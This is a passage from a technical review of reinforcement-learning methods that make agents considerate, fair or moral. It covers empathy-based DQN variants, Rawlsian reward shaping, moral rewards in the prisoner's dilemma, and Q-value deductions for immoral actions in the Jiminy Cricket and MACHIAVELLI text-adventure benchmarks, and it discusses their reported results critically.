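Empathic DQN did well in the two layouts where the person's vat was close to the shortest route, and poorly in the two where a rescue required a detour. In one of the easier layouts, a plain DQN rescued the person in 99 per cent of episodes because the vat stood in its way, so a rescue there did not require empathy.

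Tong and colleagues conclude that the method's capacity for empathy is too weak, and they object that it presumes the other agent has a similar task. A more specific reason for the weakness may be that the target for Q_emp is built from values of Q, which contains no concern for others, and never from later values of Q_emp. The benefit of freeing the person therefore appears only in the value of the action that smashes the vat. Steps towards the vat get no credit for making the rescue possible, since the person is just as trapped after each of them. As a result, the agent has a reason to smash the vat if it happens to pass it, but no reason to cross the room to reach it.

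Tong and colleagues' own method includes concern for the person in the reward, so ordinary Q-learning carries it back to earlier steps. To avoid judging the person's situation by the agent's task, the agent learns a separate set of Q-values for each of several random reward functions. The empathy reward is how much an action improves the person's position compared with doing nothing, averaged over these functions. Under almost any of them, being free is better than being trapped. A second term uses the same functions to penalise actions that reduce what the agent itself could still achieve, which discourages it from breaking things needlessly.

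In the layout where the person was off to one side, the agent never rescued them with the task reward alone, but did so in 99.8 per cent of episodes with both the empathy reward and the penalty for breakage. Neither term alone was enough in every layout. With only the penalty, the agent almost never rescued anyone. With only the empathy reward, it smashed nearly every vat to take a shortcut in the simpler of the two layouts where no one was trapped, while the agent with both terms left 99 per cent of them standing. In the other of these layouts, the agent left 50 per cent of the vats standing with only the empathy reward and 67 per cent with both terms. Acting kindly sacrifices little reward in these tasks, since even a ten-step detour loses the agent only a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal.

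### Acting on what the other agent wants

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption of shared goals. It assumes instead that the agent knows which reward functions the others might have and how likely each one is. It adds the others' expected reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the agent's own reward. The experiments use tabular Q-learning.

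In one of these, two agents each have to build a box in a workshop that has a single key, and every step costs them 1. Only the first agent learns. Its behaviour changes at two values of the coefficient:

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | Its return | The other's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
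| above 1 | lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the other a loss of 90, so a coefficient of just over 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent gives up another 8 so that the other can gain 8, which does not improve the total. High coefficients can even be wasteful. In another example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 towards a gardener gives up 50 to build a fence, although the gardener loses only 20 when someone walks through the garden.

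The DQN agent in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) infers the other agent's rewards by watching it, so it does not need to know the possible rewards beforehand. It first fits Q-values that would explain the other agent's choices, then calculates the reward for each action by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the action's Q-value. It trains on a weighted sum of its own reward and the inferred one. Because this sum is a reward, it also affects earlier decisions, which Empathic DQN's second target does not allow.

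They also replaced the fixed β, the weight on the agent's own reward, with one that varies by situation. It rises when an action would leave the other agent better off than the agent itself, and falls when the action would leave the other worse off. In the smallest of their Pac-Man games, β settled at 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed.

The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often and won more often than the selfish one, even though harming the ghost earned 50 points. Its total reward was also higher, so compliance improved its task performance. The selfish agent could have played the same way, so it must have failed to find its best policy. Senadeera and colleagues speculate that always avoiding the ghost is simpler to learn than avoiding it at some times and hunting it at others.

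The inferred rewards were often wrong. In the same small game, the agent sensibly inferred that the ghost lost 290 in reward when Pac-Man harmed it, but also that it lost 257 by taking an ordinary step. In a gridworld where only the learning agent could open a door to another agent's pellet, it inferred that the open door was slightly bad for the other agent, probably because the benefit came much later. The method also handles only one other agent.

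### Learning the swap itself

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues returned to empathy in *EMOTE* (2024), this time with a swap that the agent learns. An "imagination network" receives the scene as the other agent sees it and changes it just enough that the learning agent's best action matches the other agent's. For example, if the other agent heads for yellow pellets and the learner collects red ones, the network should learn to recolour yellow pellets as red. The learner's Q-values for the altered scene serve as estimates of the other agent's values. This keeps the two agents' inferred rewards on a similar scale, which the 2022 method needed a crude rescaling to achieve.

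They compared the method with a selfish DQN, their earlier sympathetic agent and a hand-coded swap. In two of the games the learner could help by opening a door, and in the other two the agents could harm each other. The figures below are percentages, and those for EMOTE come from the version that transforms the whole image at once.

| Game | Measure | Selfish DQN | Sympathetic agent | EMOTE | Hand-written swap |
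|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent locked in | door opened | 44 | 99 | 83 | 100 |
| | games won | 80 | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| One of its pellets locked away | door opened | 9 | 17 | 38 | 19 |
| | games won | 89 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Both agents collect pellets | other harmed | 50 | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| | games won | 46 | 26 | 41 | 34 |
| Other agent only hunts | other harmed | 29 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| | games won | 73 | 31 | 47 | 33 |

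Helping did not reduce the number of wins, since opening the door sacrifices very little. Refraining from harm reduced performance more. In the last game, EMOTE cut the harm rate by 17 points, but its win rate fell by 26 points. The 5-point drop in the previous game is well within the margins of error, which reach 15 points either way. The win rate also excludes the reward that the selfish agent earns by doing harm, so the full loss of return is probably larger.

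In the third game, the sympathetic agent's win rate was 20 points lower than the selfish agent's, yet it did almost as much harm. It had failed to learn that the other agent minded being harmed, and had inferred instead that the other agent strongly disliked ordinary steps. EMOTE corrected the first error and won more games, which suggests that much of the sympathetic agent's shortfall came from modelling the other agent poorly.

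EMOTE can also account for more than one other agent. In a game with two other agents, it ate about 30 per cent fewer of their pellets than the selfish agent, and won 93 per cent of games compared with the selfish agent's 95 per cent. It still requires the agents' goals to correspond in some way. Senadeera and colleagues warn that it may fail if one agent collects objects and the other explores, or if the other agent's goals are much more complex than the learner's.

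### Finding the other agent

All these methods require the designer to specify which part of the environment is the other agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, have begun to remove this requirement. They trained a deep Q-learner with a built-in world model to collect food in a 15 by 15 grid, then used its network weights as a second system's starting assumption about how agents behave. The second system received recordings of a different agent heading for the edge of the grid alongside a decoy that moved at random, with no labels to distinguish them. It then had to perform the edge task itself, and after 35 episodes it scored far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the recorded agent. Kuhn and colleagues have not yet used the system to make an agent considerate, and they tested it with only one real agent and one decoy.

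A robot that detects other agents by their purposeful behaviour may overlook some that it could harm. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, the cat and the human moved at random, just like the decoy, so a robot that infers rewards from behaviour would have no evidence that the cat minds being harmed. Empathic DQN protects the cat anyway, because it assumes that what harms the robot also harms the cat. Bussmann and colleagues suggest using their method as a first assumption about an unfamiliar kind of agent, alongside methods that learn the agent's rewards by observing it.

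## Fairness rewards in groups of learning agents

In most of the experiments on empathy, only one agent learned. When every agent learns, each one's restraint changes what the others can gain, so a rule that lowers the return of the agent that follows it may still raise the group's total.

### The maximin principle

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built their RAWL·E agents around maximin, a principle of fairness that the philosopher John Rawls advanced in 1958. Under maximin, the best way to share something is the one that gives the worst-off person as much as possible. Suppose four people have food for 2, 10, 10 and 10 days, and could instead have food for 6, 8, 8 and 8. The total would fall from 32 days to 30, but the change is better under maximin because the worst-off person would have food for 6 days instead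 of 2.

Woodgate and colleagues preferred this to maximising the total, which can leave a minority badly treated. Empathic DQN maximises a weighted total. They also wanted a principle that does not depend on how agents already behave, since agents that learn norms by watching others may adopt unfair ones.

### How a RAWL·E agent learns

Each RAWL·E agent learns with a DQN that has two hidden layers, a replay memory and a target network. The agents forage for berries. Each can see its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent in the group. Well-being is the number of days an agent could live on its current health and the berries it carries.

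After each action, an ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It then produces a shaping term F:

- +ξ, if the lowest well-being rose
- 0, if it stayed the same
- −ξ, if it fell.

The DQN trains on the task reward plus F. In the experiments, ξ was 0.4, and the 0.4 penalty also applied when an agent could have raised the minimum but chose another action.

F depends only on the direction of the change, so raising the minimum by one day earns the same reward as raising it by ten. If two agents are tied at the minimum, feeding only one of them earns no reward, because the minimum does not change. F is also not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

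A separate norms module records what the agent does as if-then rules, such as "if my health is high, I have some berries and a neighbour is doing badly, throw a berry". Each rule's fitness score is the number of times the agent has used it multiplied by the reward it brought, with a discount for age. When the store is full, the module deletes the least fit rules. A rule counts as a norm of the society once 90 per cent of the agents share it. In the published algorithm, the stored norms describe what the DQNs have learned but do not affect which actions the agents choose.

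### Four agents and twelve berries

Woodgate and colleagues placed four agents and twelve berries on a small grid. In the "capabilities" scenario, tall agents can harvest only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" scenario, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. Agents in both scenarios can throw berries to one another.

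The comparison agents were ordinary DQNs without an ethics module. The task reward gave all agents 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, so these DQNs were not purely selfish. The table shows averages over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when all agents have the same amount to 1 when one agent has everything.

| Measure | Capabilities: DQN | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotment: DQN | Allotment: RAWL·E |
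|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being (days) | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being (days) | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode (steps) | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent gained most. Its well-being rose by 32 per cent in the capabilities scenario and 51 per cent in the allotments scenario, while total well-being rose by 5 and 16 per cent respectively. The societies also survived slightly longer, but the differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant. Well-being includes the berries an agent is carrying, so some of the improvement may come from uneaten berries.

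RAWL·E agents also developed more general sharing norms, such as "if health is high, throw", and used their sharing norms more often. In the allotments, the average was 42 uses, compared with 26 for the ordinary DQNs.

The ethics module may not be the only cause of the RAWL·E agents' better results. To avoid giving these agents more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues lowered their rewards for finding and eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8, but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5. This made throwing more attractive relative to eating, even without the ethics module. Testing ordinary DQNs with the same lowered rewards would have separated the two effects. The survival figures are also hard to reconcile with the published settings. An agent starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step, so it could not starve within 50 steps.

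### Who pays for the worst off

Woodgate and colleagues did not report how much task reward each agent earned, so the effect of compliance on each agent's reward is unknown. Their averages do allow a rough estimate in days of well-being, because subtracting the lowest agent's well-being from the total leaves the combined well-being of the other three. In the capabilities scenario, these three averaged 9.8 days each in both societies, so they lost almost nothing when the worst-off agent gained. In the allotments, their average rose from 14.8 days to 16.3.

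The best-off agent could still have done worse, even if the average doesn't show it, especially in the allotments, where inequality halved. An agent with a rich plot gives away berries it could have eaten and gets little in return unless its own position worsens. All four agents also followed the same principle. If one had been an ordinary DQN, it could have accepted berries from the others without throwing any back.

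### One game, several moral rewards

The prisoner's dilemma shows this conflict between individual and group in its simplest form. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave DQN agents these payoffs, with the player's own points first:

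| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and adds 3 to the partner's score, whatever the partner does. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points instead of the 1 they would get by both defecting. If only one cooperates, the total still rises from 2 to 4, but the defector gets all 4 points.

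RAWL·E adds a moral term to the task reward, whereas most of the moral agents here learn from a moral reward alone, with no separate reward for their own points. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The rule-based, or deontological, reward is −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The equality reward is equivalent to the equality score from the battery-sharing experiment with Empathic DQN, applied to the two players' points in each round. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) also lists a reward in the spirit of Rawls, equal to the lower of the two players' payoffs. The next table gives the reward for each move in a single round, assuming for the rule-based agent that the partner repeats its previous move.

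| Reward | If partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | If partner defects: cooperate / defect | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | defect |
| Utilitarian | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 | cooperate |
| Rule-based | 0 / −5 | 0 / 0 | cooperate with a cooperator, otherwise either |
| Equality | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | do the same as the partner |
| Lower payoff | 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 | do the same as the partner |

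The equality reward is the same for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so an agent trained on it has no incentive to prefer the better outcome. The lower-payoff reward is also higher when an agent matches its partner's move, but it gives 3 for mutual cooperation and only 1 for mutual defection.

### Meeting a selfish partner

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired agents that had different rewards. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and each pairing was repeated 100 times. The agents used tabular Q-learning, and the two lowest payoffs were each a point higher than in the matrix above. Besides the utilitarian, rule-based and equality agents, the study included a "kind" agent that received a reward of 5 for every cooperative move.

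The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, rule-based and kind agents learned to cooperate with everyone. They earned 3 points a round with each other, but against the selfish agent they earned 1 point while it earned 4, in every run. A selfish agent in their place would have earned 2, so complying lowered their score by 1 point a round.

For the utilitarian and kind agents, that point is forgone reward, because their principles favour cooperation even with a defector. The rule-based agent, however, could have earned 2 points without a violation, because its rule allows defection against a partner that has just defected. But its reward did not include its own points, so it was indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Its loss was therefore learning loss, and a reward that also counted its points could have prevented it.

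The equality agent protected itself by defecting against the selfish agent in every run, but this caution also led it to defect against other agents. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of their runs, and an equality agent exploited the more cooperative agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. With longer training, it slowly became cooperative.

How much a moral agent risks also depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, players defect out of greed, to get 4 points instead of 3, and out of fear of being the only cooperator. The volunteer's dilemma removes the fear, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In this game, selfish agents exploited cooperative ones in 56 to 57 per cent of runs. The stag hunt removes the greed by giving 5 points for mutual cooperation and only 4 for defecting against a cooperator. Here, selfish agents exploited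 cooperative ones in at most 43 per cent of runs and cooperated with them in more than 55 per cent. If its partner cooperates, a moral agent in the stag hunt also earns the most points by cooperating.

### Choosing whom to play with

The 2024 experiments replaced the tables with DQNs and let agents choose their partners. Each agent had one network to pick a partner based on everyone's last move and another to play the game. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of eight other types. Four types were hostile, including one rewarded for defecting and one rewarded for lowering the combined payoff.

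Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best as groups. About 70 per cent of their moves were cooperative by the end, and the lower payoff in each pair averaged around 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 in most other populations. But individual agents with prosocial rewards generally earned fewer points than selfish or hostile ones, because others exploited them or they passed up chances to exploit others.

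Rule-based agents earned the fewest points. They learned to cooperate almost every time, but also to choose hostile partners, which defected against them. Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent penalised only for defecting against cooperators is safest from the penalty when its partner is a defector.

To explore, agents moved at random 5 per cent of the time, and half of those moves were defections. Even a perfectly trained rule-based agent would therefore defect against a cooperative partner in one game out of 40, incurring an average penalty of 0.125 per game. With a partner that always defects, it would never incur the penalty. Being exploited did not lower its reward, so this small difference was enough to favour defectors as partners, even though the rule was meant to discourage defection.

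Equality agents got a selfish agent to cooperate often only when they were the majority. The selfish agent in that population cooperated in nearly 40 per cent of its moves, whereas in most other populations it learned to defect almost always. Equality agents were much less reliable partners than rule-based agents, and about half of the equality they achieved came from mutual defection.

### The same rewards in language models

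Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used these rewards to fine-tune Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model, with PPO. Its partner played tit-for-tat, repeating the model's last move. The model trained on its own points learned to defect, while the one trained on the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate. They reported moves rather than points, but the payoff matrix implies about 1 point a round for the selfish model and 3 for the utilitarian one. The gap is due to the selfish model's poor strategy, since steady cooperation also earns a player the most points in the long run against tit-for-tat. A third model, trained on its points and the rule together, cooperated and defected about equally often but learned not to defect against a cooperator. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that similar training made a 27-billion-parameter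 model more resistant to prompts urging unethical choices, but lowered its accuracy on ethics questions from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent.

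## Jiminy Cricket: lowering the Q-value of immoral actions in text adventures

The agents described so far chose from a handful of moves, such as cooperating or defecting. In a text adventure, the player instead types commands in English, such as "open window", and the program replies with a description of what happens. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) turned 25 of these games into a test of moral behaviour called Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. They also built an agent that uses policy shaping to lower the Q-value of any command that a language model rates as immoral.

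### Twenty-five games with moral labels

The games come from Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every place where a player could do something morally relevant. Each of their 3,712 annotations records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person rates 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. A failed attempt rates one point lower than a success, but never below 1.

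An act counts as bad if any aspect of it is bad, even if good reasons outweigh that aspect, so breaking into a house to save someone would still be a violation. The immorality score for an episode is the sum of the ratings for all harm to others.

The games often reward immoral actions because they give points for solving puzzles, whatever the solution involves. In one scene the player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and in another earns none for helping an old man. Hendrycks and colleagues had experts write walkthroughs that reach the full score with few unnecessary immoral actions, but 17.2 per cent of the rewarded actions in these walkthroughs were immoral.

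### Scoring commands instead of buttons

An ordinary DQN has one output for each action, which is impractical when the actions are sentences. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimate that Zork I has around 100 trillion possible commands at each step. The agent therefore works in two stages. First, a small language model called CALM, trained on transcripts of people playing other text adventures, proposes a list of plausible commands.

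A deep reinforcement relevance network, a form of DQN, then gives each command a Q-value. Separate recurrent networks turn the text of the command and the text describing the situation into lists of numbers, and a further network converts the pair into a Q-value. Because the command's text is an input, the network can score commands that did not appear in training. It learns from a replay memory, as DQNs usually do.

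The agent picks a command at random, with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so it usually chooses commands with high Q-values but sometimes tries others.

### A fixed deduction

The moral judgement comes from RoBERTa-large, a language model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on everyday moral judgements about short scenarios. It receives the command as a sentence, such as "I take egg.", and returns an immorality score f(a). The corrected Q-value is

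Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k if f(a) > τ, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise

where c is the situation, the deduction k is 10 and the threshold τ is 0.39. Suppose the language model proposes three commands:

| Command | Q-value | Immorality score | Chance without correction | Corrected Q-value | Chance with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take painting | 5 | 0.80 | 84% | −5 | 0.02% |
| open window | 3 | 0.10 | 11% | 3 | 73% |
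| go north | 2 | 0.05 | 4% | 2 | 27% |

The deduction almost eliminates the theft here but does not forbid it. If stealing the painting had a Q-value of 15, the corrected value would be 5 and the agent would still steal it 84 per cent of the time. If every proposed command exceeded the threshold, all of them would lose 10 and the probabilities would not change. An agent with an action filter would then have no permitted action. This agent would still act, but it would favour the least immoral command only if that command also had the highest Q-value.

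### Less harm for almost the same score

Hendrycks and colleagues trained each agent from five starting points in every game, spaced along the expert walkthrough, for a total of 125 experiments per method. Episodes lasted up to 100 commands. Completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent earned. "Perfect labels" in the table means the agent used the suite's annotations instead of the classifier.

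| Agent | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Deduction, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Deduction, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Reward penalty, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 |

With the classifier, immorality fell by 39 per cent and completion by 0.04 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64 per cent reduction in immorality, but that figure does not match their averages. Immorality was lower in 22 of the 25 games. Starcross and Moonmist account for about half of the reduction, and average immorality in the other 23 games fell by about a quarter. With perfect labels, immorality almost disappeared and completion fell by 0.16 percentage points.

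The corrected agent also committed fewer violations throughout training, because the classifier was active from the first step. Ammanabrolu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five runs per experiment and without weighting harms by severity. Their results were similar to the earlier ones: the classifier reduced harm from 2.35 to 1.48 and completion from 3.48 per cent to 3.39 per cent.

### Changing the reward or the list of commands

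The reward penalty subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. Even with perfect labels, it left nearly ten times as much immorality as the Q-value deduction. As with any moral penalty, the agent had to commit violations before it could learn to avoid them. The penalty was 0.5 and the deduction was 10, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from correcting the reward rather than the Q-value. Hendrycks and colleagues note as an advantage that the reward penalty can account for an action's actual effects. The deduction has to rely on the wording of the command.

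Ammanabrolu and colleagues applied the rule at an earlier step, in the model that proposes commands. They trained this model on recorded play, weighting each example by 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is the probability that the action is wrong according to Delphi, a large language model trained on moral judgements. The resulting agent, GALAD, seldom receives harmful suggestions. It had a harm score of 1.26 and a completion rate of 3.76 per cent. A version of the classifier agent whose command model had the same extra training data, but no moral weighting, had a harm score of 2.16 and a completion rate of 3.62 per cent.

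Adding a reward penalty to GALAD made it worse on both measures. Harm rose to 1.53, and completion fell by about a third, to 2.45 per cent. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that an agent which has to balance two goals during training learns from a noisier signal. If so, much of the drop in completion would be due to poorer learning.

### Why obedience cost so little

None of these agents got far in the games. An agent that chose at random among CALM's commands earned 0.88 per cent of the points, and the best trained agents earned about 4 per cent. At this level of play, harmful actions do not seem to earn many points. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also trained a version of GALAD whose command model favoured harmful actions, and it completed 3.49 per cent, less than the version designed to avoid them.

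A more skilled agent could lose more points by obeying a moral constraint. The expert walkthrough of Deadline, a murder mystery, has an immorality score of zero, so an agent could earn every point in that game without acting immorally. The walkthrough of Zork II has an immorality score of 37.6. If most of its immoral actions are necessary for the full score, an agent that avoids them would have to give up a large share of the points.

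Language models have since played these games much further. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) gave them up to 500 steps per game and measured progress by story checkpoints, so its figures are not directly comparable with those above. GPT-5 reached 37.8 per cent of the checkpoints with a harm score of 17.2. With the original hint booklets it reached 70.0 per cent, while its harm score rose only to 21.8. Without hints, o3 and Grok 4 both reached about 31 per cent, with harm scores of 18.7 and 30.4 respectively, so a good deal of Grok 4's harm was probably unnecessary for that progress. *TextQuests* did not test a moral constraint, so it does not show how much progress one would prevent.

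### Small wrongs that prevent larger ones

The fixed deduction depends only on the command the agent is considering. Li, Devidze and colleagues object in *Ethics in Action* (2024) that this makes the agent short-sighted, because it will refuse a minor wrong even if the alternative leads to several worse ones.

Suppose an agent can either break a lock, which is wrong but has no further consequences, or walk on, which forces it to commit a wrong at each of the next three steps. The fixed deduction lowers only the Q-value of breaking the lock, by 10. The agent therefore walks on and commits three wrongs instead of one, unless breaking the lock is worth many more points.

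Li and colleagues instead maximise the expected game reward subject to a cap d on expected immorality, and use a Lagrangian multiplier λ as the price of a violation. Their main addition is a moral network, M(s, a), which estimates how many immoral actions will follow from an action, including the action itself, with later ones discounted. It learns in much the same way as a Q-network, from the target

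c + γ M(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the game's label marks the action as immoral and 0 if not, and a′ is the next action under the agent's current policy. With γ at 0.9, breaking the lock has an M of 1, while walking on has an M of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44.

The agent favours actions with a high value of Q − λM. If λ is 10, breaking the lock loses 10 and walking on loses 24.4, so the agent breaks the lock unless walking on is worth at least 14.4 more in game reward. After each training step, λ changes according to

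λ ← max ( 0, λ + α ( M − d ) )

In a further version, the agent also adjusts the learning rate α as it trains.

The agent uses soft actor-critic rather than a DQN, with one network to set action probabilities and others to estimate Q-values. It also trains on the suite's own labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues had reserved for evaluation because few real tasks come with such detailed moral feedback.

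Li and colleagues report learning curves for a few games, with three runs each. In Zork I, Suspect and Witness, the constrained agent was much less immoral than the same learner without a constraint. It completed as much of Suspect as the unconstrained agent, but less of the other two games.

Li and colleagues then compared their agent with the fixed deduction using perfect labels, starting λ at 5 or 10 and setting the deduction to the same values. Choosing between 5 and 10 changed immorality more under the fixed deduction than under their method. They present this as a test of sensitivity to the setting, not of which method is better, which would be hard to judge because the learners differ.

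The adjustment of λ may explain little of this stability, and the moral network's estimates may matter more. At the initial learning rate of 0.0001, if predicted immorality stayed one unit above the cap, λ would rise by only 1.5 over the full 15,000 training steps. A λ that started at 5 would end at 6.5, well short of 10.

Li and colleagues do not report a case in which their agent avoided a larger wrong by committing a smaller one. Such cases must also have been rare in the original experiments, since agents trained with the fixed deduction and perfect labels had an immorality score of only 0.13. They could become more common for agents that get further into the games.

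### When the classifier is wrong

When the classifier replaced perfect labels, the fixed deduction left a score of 1.90, so most of the remaining harm came from violations the classifier had missed. Given one immoral and one harmless command from the games, the classifier rated the immoral one higher 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

One reason is that it receives the command without a description of the situation. Li and colleagues give an example from Zork I in which the player is up a tree, holding a bird's nest that contains a jewelled egg. The suite labels "drop nest" as a minor harm to others, but nothing in the sentence "I drop nest." suggests harm.

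The classifier's false alarms can lower the agent's game score. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 10 per cent of harmless commands. The uncorrected agent's immorality score of 3.13 implies at most about three violations per episode, so most flagged commands were probably harmless.

In the game Ballyhoo, completion fell from 2.47 per cent without correction to 1.53 per cent with perfect labels and 1.01 per cent with the classifier. The further drop with the classifier may be due to false alarms. Across all 25 games, however, the classifier agent completed slightly more than the agent with perfect labels, so false alarms had no clear effect on the average.

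The threshold prevented a larger drop in completion. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried deducting 10 times the immorality score from every command's Q-value. Two commands with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 then lose 1 and 3, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about 7 even though both are harmless. Completion fell to 3.08 per cent, and immorality was 2.42, higher than with the threshold.

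With a classifier trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, instead of whether an act is wrong, total immorality was higher than with the original classifier, at 2.44, but completion rose to 3.96 per cent and the most serious harms were rarer.

Even the perfect labels are open to dispute. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 preceding turns. The workers considered 81 per cent of the scenes morally relevant, but agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad only 67 per cent of the time. They matched the full label, including severity, 24 per cent of the time. An agent that obeys the labels may therefore give up points to avoid acts that many people would accept in context.

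### Five moral scores in place of one

A single immorality score also treats every kind of wrong alike. Sagar (2026), in *Patronus*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, replaced it with scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five dimensions of a psychological theory of moral judgement. The deduction becomes

10 × Σ wᵢ ( viceᵢ − virtueᵢ )

where the sum runs over the five dimensions, the weights wᵢ express a moral outlook, and each vice or virtue is 1 if the action shows it and 0 otherwise. With equal weights of 0.2, an act that is only unfair loses 2, and one that is both unfair and disloyal loses 4.

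In five of the games, the equally weighted agent completed 6.29 per cent, compared with 6.55 for an uncorrected agent, and committed about a third as many vices for each per cent completed. But the same language model supplied the labels for both steering and scoring the agent. Sagar checked 150 of them and judged 19 per cent entirely wrong. The agent's apparent gain in virtuous acts came almost entirely from one game, Enchanter, where the model labelled it as showing care whenever the game stopped it from walking into danger. Harm made up 63.5 per cent of all the labels, so the other dimensions rarely affected the agent's choices. Sagar did not include an agent with a single perfect label, and the thesis offers little evidence that five scores work better than one.

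Sagar also ran the original classifier for comparison. That agent completed only 5.00 per cent and committed slightly more vices for each percentage point of completion than the uncorrected agent. In the 2021 results for the same five games, the classifier had raised average completion from 6.2 to 6.9 per cent. Sagar trained for 10,000 steps instead of 15,000, which may explain part of the reversal, but differences of this size could also arise by chance between training runs.

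## MACHIAVELLI: an artificial conscience and steering after training

The agents in Jiminy Cricket earned about 4 per cent of the available points, too few to show what a skilled agent loses by obeying a moral rule. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced an easier set of games, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* Its 134 text adventures let the player pick from a list of actions instead of typing commands. A Q-learning agent trained on one of these games can earn around 30 per cent of the points, and it commits far more violations than an agent that chooses at random.

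### Scenes, labels and scores

Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, count 572,322 scenes in the games and put a typical playthrough at about a hundred steps. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) discuss one scene in which a masked hunter, Sir Percy Renfrew, has the player at gunpoint when an ally distracts him. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs away. Eliminating him is one of the game's achievements, so an agent trained to collect achievements has an incentive to shoot.

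The labels cover three kinds of bad behaviour:

- Ethical violations come in thirteen types, including killing, stealing and deception. The score is the number of scenes in which the agent commits one.
- Power is the agent's physical, economic and social influence and its influence over well-being, added up over the game.
- Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.

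*Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, which describes re-implementing the benchmark for current models, reports that language models wrote the labels and that these correlated well with human labels.

Some games offer many more chances to do wrong than others, so researchers divide each harm score by the average score of a random agent and multiply by 100. A violation score of 162 means 62 per cent more violations than random play. They report points as a percentage of all the points in the game.

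A score of 100 does not represent good conduct, and a score of zero may be impossible, since Dorn and colleagues note that some scenes offer only harmful options. Violations are also counted per playthrough, so an agent that reaches an early ending by mistake has less time to commit them.

Pan and colleagues reserved 30 games for testing, choosing ones in which reward-trained agents behaved badly and points tended to rise with harm. Results on these games therefore probably overstate the conflict between reward and ethics in the full set.

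### A conscience that acts during training

The reward-trained agent uses the relevance network from Jiminy Cricket without the model that proposes commands. Pan and colleagues also extended the fixed deduction into what they call an artificial conscience. A language model scores every action for immorality, disutility and power-seeking, and each score above its threshold lowers the action's Q-value by a set amount. The deductions apply during training, so they influence the play from which the agent learns.

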